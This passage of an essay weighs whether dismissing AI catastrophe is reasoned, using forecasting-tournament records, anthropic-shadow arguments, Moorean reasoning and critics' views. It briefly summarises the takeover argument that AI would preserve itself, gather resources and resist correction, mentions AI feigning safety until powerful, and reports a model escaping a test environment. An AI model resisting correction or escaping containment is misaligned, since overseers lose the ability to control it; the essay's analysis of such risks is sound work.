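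Whether to trust the fear we imagine feeling in front of a very capable machine is a judgement call. Someone with a phobia of flying knows in advance that a crash will seem far more likely once the plane's doors have closed, and shouldn't revise their estimate of the risk for that reason, because sitting on the plane provides no new information about crashes. Sitting in front of the machine, however, would provide some information about it. The experience might also be less frightening than expected, and then the calm should count as evidence too.

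## How often the implausible has come true

A fair count of how often absurd-sounding things come true has to start from a list written before anyone knew the outcomes. A list compiled afterwards will contain the cases people remember, which are mostly the surprising ones. Forecasting tournaments supply lists written in advance. They record probabilities rather than whether an event seemed absurd, and a forecast of 2% may come from an hour's reading as easily as from instant dismissal. But they include the unlikely events that never happened as well as those that did, and the likelihood-ratio test requires both.

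### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

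The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters tend to hold a particular view of the long-range risks. Participants went through four stages, arguing in teams and revising their forecasts and written reasons. The best reasons won prizes, but neither group persuaded the other much.

It is hard to reward accuracy when the question is whether humanity will exist in 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher the closer those guesses came. Rose Hadshar, in an account of the AI results written with the institute, cites some evidence that people who do well at this also forecast the near future well, but nobody knows whether they forecast the far future well too.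 The superforecasters scored better than the experts, but their advantage came from guessing what other superforecasters would say, and they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle much either. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by then at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. That means they gave survival about 99.6% and 97%, a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so nearly eighty years of survival would only slightly favour the superforecasters. The short-range questions are more useful for telling whose judgement to trust.

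By the middle of 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were in. Four of them concerned what AI could do. Three were about standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AI did much better on all four than either group had expected. The institute published the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

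| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 9.7% should happen about one time in ten, but all four of these happened. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so a single surprise about that could make all four forecasts wrong. If the olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, only the olympiad figures matter, and the ratio drops to 8.6 divided by 2.3, or a little under 4. A fair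 ratio is probably nearer to 4 than to 65.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, they predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model scored about 50%. Forecasters were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023. Reviewers disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters were the least accurate, and that they were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the experts did worse than the forecasters.

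People who underrated AI had reason to be skeptical. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament who was more worried about AI than most, wrote afterwards that many of the others took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed the subject through headlines would have seen 75 years of overstatement. Distrusting a claim because it sounds like past hype may be a real skill when the claim is a miracle cure, and with AI too the distrust was based on a real record. That record was accurate about the past but stopped being a reliable guide to AI's progress.

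### Where expecting little change paid off

The more skeptical forecasters did better on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

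Two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue, beat the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't occur, or about quantities that move slowly. This is the best evidence in the record for trusting the sense of implausibility. Most of the dramatic events on the list didn't happen, and forecasters who gave them more than a very small probability lost accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may also have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it showed no advantage over extending the trend.

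The two rules lead to different forecasts about AI. In 2022, a forecaster who assumed no change would have expected machines to keep failing at olympiad problems, while one who extended the trend would at least have expected them to improve. Neither rule helps with forecasting extinction, because someone using either one would predict that it won't happen and would be right every year until it did.

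The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Neither the more worried nor the less worried side can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with it, which would have been a reason to lean its way. Perhaps skill at short-range forecasting has nothing to do with judging extinction, or perhaps 38 questions are too few to show who has the skill.

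Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report evidence less favorable to people who worry about AI. Participants who argued most strongly that AI was dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when the results can't embarrass them. That would explain the pattern, but someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to explain in this way why the participants overestimated other people's worry.

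### A proof ahead of schedule

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for forecasts about AI every month. It has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is due to run for three years, so the institute can track how people's forecasts change as well as score them.

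One early question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one in the 25 years since. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public largely agreed. The experts disagreed considerably among themselves. For 2027, a quarter said 3% or less and a quarter said 20% or more.

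The experts with high forecasts cited AI's olympiad results and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his team was close to solving a Millennium problem. Those with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem. Some thought that solving one would require new concepts, which current kinds of AI systems couldn't produce. One superforecaster, interviewed in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, said the question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the accuracy of people's forecasts would show how hard it was.

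On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis may not have been the first of the seven that AI helped solve. OpenAI had announced in September that a model had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, and a dispute over credit followed (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026).

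An event to which the median expert had given a 10% chance by 2027 happened before 2027 began. One such event is weak evidence that the experts were badly calibrated, since things with a 10% chance do happen. But it favors the experts who gave higher probabilities, because one who said 20% gave the outcome nearly seven times the probability that one who said 3% did.

Even that comparison needs care, because some of the low forecasts had little to do with AI. The prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and many forecasters thought this made the early dates almost impossible to meet, however capable AI was. The Clay Institute had not yet recognised the proof as of 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Someone who said 3% because of the waiting period may turn out to be right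 about the prize without having doubted that AI could do the mathematics.

The panel's forecast was also too slow on a more routine question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In the spring of 2026, the record for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute noted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outdoes all but the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before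 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen around 2050 if it does.

Other forecasters now expect something comparable much sooner. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. Until November 2026 the group's most bullish member gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write that all of them now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

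A changed forecast is not an outcome, though. The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

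Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd chose which forecasts to score, so this is weaker evidence than a tournament with a fixed list, but Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

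### From fast progress to catastrophe

The record shows that many people underestimated the chance that very capable AI would arrive. An AI catastrophe also requires that such AI then kill a large share of humanity, and nobody has yet scored a forecast about that. So the record doesn't directly test a common argument among people who worry about AI, that sceptics who were wrong about what AI could do are probably wrong about the danger as well.

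A survey taken after the tournament gives some idea of how much doubts about AI progress affected the forecasts. The organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the risk of extinction again. Hadshar reports that their median for 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Fully correcting the superforecasters' doubts about progress would therefore raise their estimate by a factor of four or five, but only to 1%, so most of their scepticism was about harm.

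Some doubts about harm do depend on what AI can do. Several teams in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, and that millions of people live in remote places where they would be expensive to reach. Having underestimated AI at mathematics is a reason to be a little less sure of that. Other teams argued that AI systems wouldn't have ill intent, that governments would regulate them, or that people would refuse to put them in charge of critical systems. A gold medal at the olympiad has no obvious bearing on these arguments. Faster progress could raise or lower the risk, since some participants expected AI to help make AI safe, while others thought safety research was already falling behind.

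A subtler version of the inference is that if a person dismissed both AI's progress and its dangers by the same reflex, "this is just hype", and the reflex was wrong about one, they have reason to trust it less about the other. That seems right, but it is only an undercutting defeater. Learning that the lamp is red removes a reason to believe that an object under it is red, without showing that the object is some other color. Similarly, the person should return to the credence that their other evidence supports.

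In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. None did, except in tests. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from Rutherford's error that Snow was right.

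### Remembered prophets and remembered scoffers

Both sides of the argument about AI cite such stories. Sceptics point to the followers of William Miller, who expected the world to end on 22 October 1844, and to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. People worried about AI cite Rutherford, or the New York Times editorial of October 1903 which suggested, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years to develop.

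These stories show that confident people of both sorts can be wrong, but they are almost useless for working out how often. The editorial is famous because it was proved wrong that December. People rarely reprint the thousands of correct dismissals of perpetual-motion machines and baldness cures, so a collection of remembered dismissals will be almost all mistakes, even if scoffers are right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky's list of absurd things that came true has the same selection problem.

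The record of failed prophecies is also selective. People remember the ones with a date, because the prophet looks ridiculous once the date passes, and they forget vague warnings that nobody could check. Some warnings look foolish afterwards because they led people to fix the problem and prevent the disaster, though a prophet whose warning was simply false can use the same excuse. And if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

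### What survival is evidence of

There is no known AI catastrophe, and hardly anything in history would meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which requires the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. It is natural to find this reassuring.

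Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the reassurance is partly an illusion. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. A certain kind of disaster strikes 100 of them, and on 90 of those it kills everyone. That leaves 910 planets with people on them, and only 10 of these have the disaster in their past. If the survivors judge the danger by how often it has struck worlds like their own, they will get 10 in 910, or about 1.1%, when the real chance was 10%. More generally, if the disaster has probability P and kills everyone with probability Q when it strikes, the share of surviving worlds that have it in their past is:

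P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q)

As Q approaches 1, this falls to zero whatever P is, because nobody is left to record a disaster that kills everyone. The "shadow" of the title is the missing part of the record, which is larger for worse disasters.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The central point is that survivors on the planets can count being alive as evidence, as well as their clean record, because nothing guaranteed their survival. Suppose the disaster always kills everyone, and its chance was 10% on one planet and 90% on another. The chance of survival was then 90% on the first and 10% on the second, so being alive favours the safer planet by 9 to 1. If humanity had faced a constant 1% risk of extinction per century from natural causes, its chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, roughly the age of the species, would have been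 about 2 in a billion. On this view, our survival is very strong evidence that the natural risk is lower than that.

Some people find it odd to treat their own existence as evidence, since they could never have observed the alternative. The usual answer is a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty, hears the shots and finds that they all missed. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how closely the prisoner's case resembles ours.

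That argument makes little difference for AI. Even if survival counts in full, it is evidence only about dangers that people have been exposed to, and for nearly all of those 2,000 centuries there was no AI. Suppose one person thinks that very capable AI brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and another thinks it brings none. Surviving three years with such AI would favour the second person's view by a ratio of 1.03. It would take about three centuries for the ratio to reach 20.

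Smaller disasters are more informative, because people survive to count them. If AI were going to cause harm on every scale, we would expect accidents that kill thousands to come well before any that kills billions, so a long period without them would be some reassurance. It would be much more reassuring if the danger lay in careless use or faulty equipment, which fail in small ways more often than in large ones, than if it lay in a system that pretended to be safe until it was strong enough not to need to.

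## Whether calling a scenario false is a reasoned judgement

A person who dismisses an AI catastrophe may be denying that it will happen, judging it very unlikely, suspending judgement or refusing to discuss it. These responses commit the speaker to different things, but they can sound alike, and people switch between them without noticing.

Denying the scenario means asserting that it is false, as Marcus did in September 2026 when he wrote that AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030. A denial requires some reason but not certainty. For example, people rely on ordinary evidence when they say that a shop is closed on Sundays. If the event happens, the person who denied it was wrong, while someone who gave it a 1% chance can say that unlikely things sometimes happen.

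Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, took the milder position in 2024, calling the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the interview in which she said this. "Very unlikely" could mean 5% or one in a billion. Whichever number a speaker chooses, they can't consistently give extinction by 2100 a lower probability than extinction by 2030, or think a conclusion less likely than the joint truth of a set of premises that implies it.

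In a 2023 interview carried by Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Marcus said, "Extinction? I don't know." According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he had signed an open letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, but not a later statement about the risk of extinction. His remark is compatible with his later denial, because the denial only covers the period up to 2030 and the remark had no time limit. Suspending judgement rules out treating the scenario as false, though it doesn't mean having a credence of 50%. Someone who has no idea whether AI will kill everyone has no basis for calling a colleague's 10% estimate either ridiculous or sensible.

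A person can refuse to discuss the scenario without taking a position on whether it is true, perhaps because they lack the time. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride recount in *David Lewis's Place in the History of Late Analytic Philosophy* that the philosopher David Lewis thought science would stall if scientists were too open-minded about which theories had a chance of being true, because they would never have time to appreciate the merits of any of them. But someone who has refused to examine a theory can't claim to have examined it and found it false.

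Critics often defend this refusal with what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. It claims that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and shifts politicians' attention from the harm AI does now to future AI. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the first effect. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. They add that investment could also support work on present harms. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only show what people should focus on, not whether the extinction scenario is false.

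### The Moorean argument

A denial doesn't always depend on finding a mistake in the other side's case. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known defence of rejecting an argument because its conclusion is false. Take a sceptic about everyday knowledge who argues like this:

1. If I can't rule out that I am dreaming, I don't know that I have hands.
2. I can't rule out that I am dreaming.
3. So I don't know that I have hands.

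A follower of Moore accepts the first line and runs the rest backwards:

1. If I can't rule out that I am dreaming, I don't know that I have hands.
2. I do know that I have hands.
3. So I can rule out that I am dreaming.

Both arguments are valid, so their conclusions must be true if their premises are, and you can't choose between them by logic alone. A person who accepts the first line must give up either the claim about dreaming or the claim about hands, and Moore advises giving up the one they are less sure of. Philosophers call this the G. E. Moore shift. According to *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, a set of notes on Huemer's book, Moore had answered David Hume's case for scepticism in a chapter called "Hume's Theory Examined".

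Lewis called something a "Moorean fact" if we know it better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Another philosopher, David Armstrong, gave motion as an example. After 2,500 years, people may still not fully understand Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but those arguments shouldn't persuade anyone.

Thomas Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision*, explains why this needn't be mere stubbornness. When someone checks an argument carefully and finds no flaw, either it has none or they lack the knowledge or sharpness to see it. The Moorean holds that a hidden flaw is always the better explanation when the conclusion contradicts a Moorean fact. If this is dogmatism, Kelly writes, it is an unusually modest kind, because it comes from people's low opinion of their own abilities. He sympathises with the Moorean but concedes that it is hard to say what separates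 the position from plain dogmatism, and he rejects several attempts before sketching his own. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails, and *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims.

The same reasoning works with probabilities, and then it doesn't need a belief as secure as the belief that one has hands. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual case for AI catastrophe in roughly five steps. First, it is hard to specify what we want an AI to do. Second, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Third, AI may improve itself until it is far more capable than people. Fourth, it would then resist attempts to correct it. Fifth, it would be able to defeat those attempts. If a reader gives each step an 80% chance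 of being true and treats the steps as independent, the chance that all five are true is again about 33%.

Suppose also that before hearing the argument, and on separate grounds, the reader put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Of 10,000 possible cases, 100 contain a catastrophe and 9,900 don't. In about 3,244 of those 9,900 (33%), all five premises are true yet no catastrophe happens. If the argument is valid, such cases are impossible and the reader must exclude them. That leaves about 6,756 cases, 100 of them with a catastrophe, so the reader's credence rises from 1% to only 1.5%. The argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − p), where p is the chance that all the premises are true.

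| Credence in each of five premises | Credence in all five | Likelihood ratio | New credence, starting from 1% | New credence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 95% | 77% | 4.4 | 4.3% | 52% |
| 99% | 95% | 20 | 17% | 84% |

A reader in the first row can find every premise likely, find no flaw in the argument, and still reasonably reject the conclusion. Their credence that all five premises are true has to fall from 33% to about 0.5%, but because the doubt is spread over the five, their credence in any single premise falls only from 80% to 70%. That may be why people in this position often feel sure that something is wrong with an argument but can't say what.

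The premises may not be independent. If they were either all true or all false, the chance that all five were true would be 80%, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and the reader's credence would rise from 1% to 4.8%. In both cases, the result depends mostly on the prior. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 27% after the same weak argument with independent premises, and would have no Moorean reason to dismiss it.

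### The incredulous stare

Lewis relied on common sense against sceptics, but he was also famously criticised for defying it. He defended modal realism, the doctrine that every way a world could be is the way some real world is. On this view, flesh-and-blood talking donkeys exist in some world, though we can never reach them. When Leiter Reports' *David Lewis on his approach to philosophy, on his education* (2024) shared some of his remarks in the common-sense tradition, a reader asked whether this was the same man who had defended modal realism.

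Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, writes that Lewis's modal realism first met with "incredulous stares" from other philosophers. Healy (2002), in *David Lewis*, describes the stare as a look of sheer disbelief, perhaps mixed with ridicule, offered without a substantive counter-argument. Lewis said he didn't know how to refute the stare.

An incredulous stare may express the same confidence as a Moorean argument, but only someone who makes the argument identifies the belief they trust more than their opponent's premises. The opponent can then ask how good the grounds for that belief are.

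Reasons for disbelief can turn up later. Bricker relates that by the early 1980s, philosophers had backed their disbelief in modal realism with arguments and proposed alternatives that seemed more sensible. Lewis answered them in a book that weighed the advantages and disadvantages of each theory, though he didn't think his own case was decisive. The later arguments don't show that the people who stared had sensed them all along, because people who already disbelieve something tend to look for reasons to disbelieve it.

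### Is "AI will not kill us" as secure as "I have hands"?

Experience constantly supports a person's belief that they have hands, and almost nobody disputes it. Huemer makes near-universal acceptance part of his definition of a common-sense belief, according to *Michael Huemer's Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*. The claim that AI will not kill us, by contrast, is a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet, and some informed people, including Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton, would give it a probability below 90%.

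A sceptic could reply that the prediction follows from a Moorean belief, such as the belief that it is rational to expect the future to resemble the past. Armstrong gave that belief the same status as the belief that things move. But accepting it doesn't settle which part of the past to rely on. Humanity's long record of survival suggests that we will survive AI too, while the short record of AI progress suggests that machines will soon be unlike anything people have survived.

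Kelly explores the view that philosophical argument cannot overturn Moorean facts, though experience or scientific discoveries might. The case for AI catastrophe relies on several claims that experiments can test, including the claim that AI systems resist correction. If experiments kept finding that they do, it would be a poor response to say that one is surer the conclusion is false than that the premises are true.

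Whether it is reasonable to call a catastrophe scenario false depends heavily on the period it covers. "AI will not kill everyone this week" is close to a Moorean fact, so an argument against it probably contains a mistake. The same claim about this century is much less secure, because it covers far more capable machines and far more occasions for something to go wrong.

A sceptic can still make the weaker Moorean argument in the first row of the table, which needs 99% confidence rather than the near-certainty that people have about their hands. But the sceptic needs a basis for that confidence. Moore could say that he knew he had hands because he held them up and looked. If the sceptic's confidence is based only on the sense that the scenario is absurd, it is no more reliable than that sense.

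Bertrand Russell warned that common-sense judgements feel certain even when mistaken, which makes them hard to correct. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride see a related problem in Lewis's method, which lets each philosopher decide by personal conscience whether a theory fits common sense, so philosophers with different convictions have no shared starting point. Similarly, in the AI debate, a person who is as sure of doom as the sceptic is of survival can reject every reassuring argument with a Moorean argument of their own.

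### Ignoring arguments one can't check

Some people refuse to be moved by clever arguments because they know they can't tell the good ones from the bad. Scott Alexander names this policy in the title of his Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had once been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him. So did the rebuttals when he read them, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

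Reading other cranks changed his mind. Each one's case seemed unanswerable, but Noah's Flood couldn't have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these cases had to be wrong, yet all of them had convinced him, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He decided to believe archaeology professors and ignore any argument against them, however good it sounded.

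If false arguments in some field convince a reader as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is no evidence that an argument is true, and the reader should keep their prior. Alexander thinks that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time, since anyone who believed every argument they couldn't answer would be at the mercy of swindlers and extremists. He suggests that good doctors similarly ignore exciting new studies because a large share turn out to be wrong.

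In the comments, a law student gave the example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the compulsory sterilisation of people considered unfit. The student found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for such laws. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons. He reached the right answer, but nobody can tell whether he had seen what was wrong with the arguments or was just unmoved by them.

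Alexander admits that the policy of ignoring arguments has a drawback. People who never learn to ignore them are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can notice that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. If everyone followed the policy, no one would consider a true warning that sounded strange. People who follow it also keep whatever beliefs their circle finds normal. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the strange belief, and in parts of the AI industry the strange belief may be that everything will turn out fine.

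Someone who applies the policy to AI catastrophe will have trouble concluding that the scenario is false. Alexander could defer to the archaeologists because they agreed with one another. People who build and study AI disagree about whether it will kill us, so deferring to them leads to a view somewhere between Yann LeCun's confidence that it won't and Hubinger's alarm. Someone who keeps their prior instead will end up with a low credence only if the prior was already low. And a reader who can't check arguments for danger presumably can't check arguments for safety either.

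### What the dismissals contain

Marcus gives reasons for his disbelief. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will be soon, and he says that they aren't superintelligent yet. Even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he thinks someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He has never seen this explained well. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he finds its account of how extinction would happen weak. He also thinks that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

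Marcus's judgement is reasoned, because he identifies particular steps and says what is wrong with them. It is also fairly strong for the period up to 2030, since several doubtful things would have to happen in about four years. If a reader gave a one-in-four chance to each of motive, superintelligence, failure to unplug and annihilation, assuming each time that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 0.4%. But Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, so his argument is weaker for later dates. He is also arguing against complete annihilation, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would need much less explaining.

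People who warn of an AI catastrophe, when asked how it would happen, usually reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess master without knowing which moves will do it. That is a fair point, but everyone agrees that the better player wins at chess. The comparison assumes that intelligence would also be enough for an AI to kill people everywhere, which Marcus doubts. Neither side can settle this disagreement by calling the other unimaginative.

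Ball concentrates on the people giving the warnings, arguing that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong and that working in it makes them less reliable commentators. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up that story himself without inside knowledge. He also cites Mitchell's explanation that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

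If Ball is right about the insiders, their testimony should count for less, but that at most returns a person to the credence they would have had without it. The forecasting record supports him only in part. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, heads of AI companies tended to expect new abilities somewhat too soon, but superforecasters and the public were further off, expecting them too late. To show that insiders are less reliable than other people, Ball would have to compare the two groups. One of his examples, a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, can't be checked yet. His stronger point, which Marcus also makes, is that skill in building AI doesn't make anyone a good judge of the risk of extinction.

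Mitchell's explanation is more directly relevant to the danger. If careless engineers account for the whole incident, it is little evidence about whether AI systems will defy careful people, but it is some evidence about whether people will be careful.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, which makes LeCun's reasoning available in unusual detail. LeCun thinks that people exaggerate the danger and that gradual development will keep it manageable. He argues that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and says that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the other side,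 compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine. He says control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Their conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, because it could be impossible to guarantee safety for ever but still possible to keep the risk small, as it is with aeroplanes. LeCun could be wrong about all of this, but he has reasons, and future events could show which of those reasons were mistaken.

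### Objections that already have answers

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) divides the arguments on any big question into layers. The first layer is whatever comes to mind first, the second is the common replies, the third is the replies to those, and so on. He is disheartened when people who deny climate change raise a first-layer objection whose answer anyone could find in seconds. He writes that his own arguments against the risk from AI were of this kind until recently.

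In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. His main argument then was that AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us all. Swoboda and colleagues set out the standard reply in their account of the case for danger. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. It doesn't need to feel desire to do this, just as a chess program can take a queen without feeling ambition.

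The existence of a reply doesn't show that it is a good one. Someone could answer that present AI systems don't pursue goals persistently enough for the reasoning to apply, or that engineers could build systems that don't pursue goals so persistently. But a person who makes the original objection without knowing the reply hasn't yet judged the argument that worried people make. Gowers hopes that readers who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will at least realise that their reasons have replies, and that they need to answer those replies.

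This seems similar to the series of arguments Alexander got lost in, where each reply seemed to refute the one before. Reading more replies helps only a reader who can tell which ones are sound. Gowers thinks mathematicians' training suits them to the subject, though he says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. People without that confidence in their training may do better to read one or two rounds of replies, find out what the disagreement depends on, and suspend judgement about the rest.

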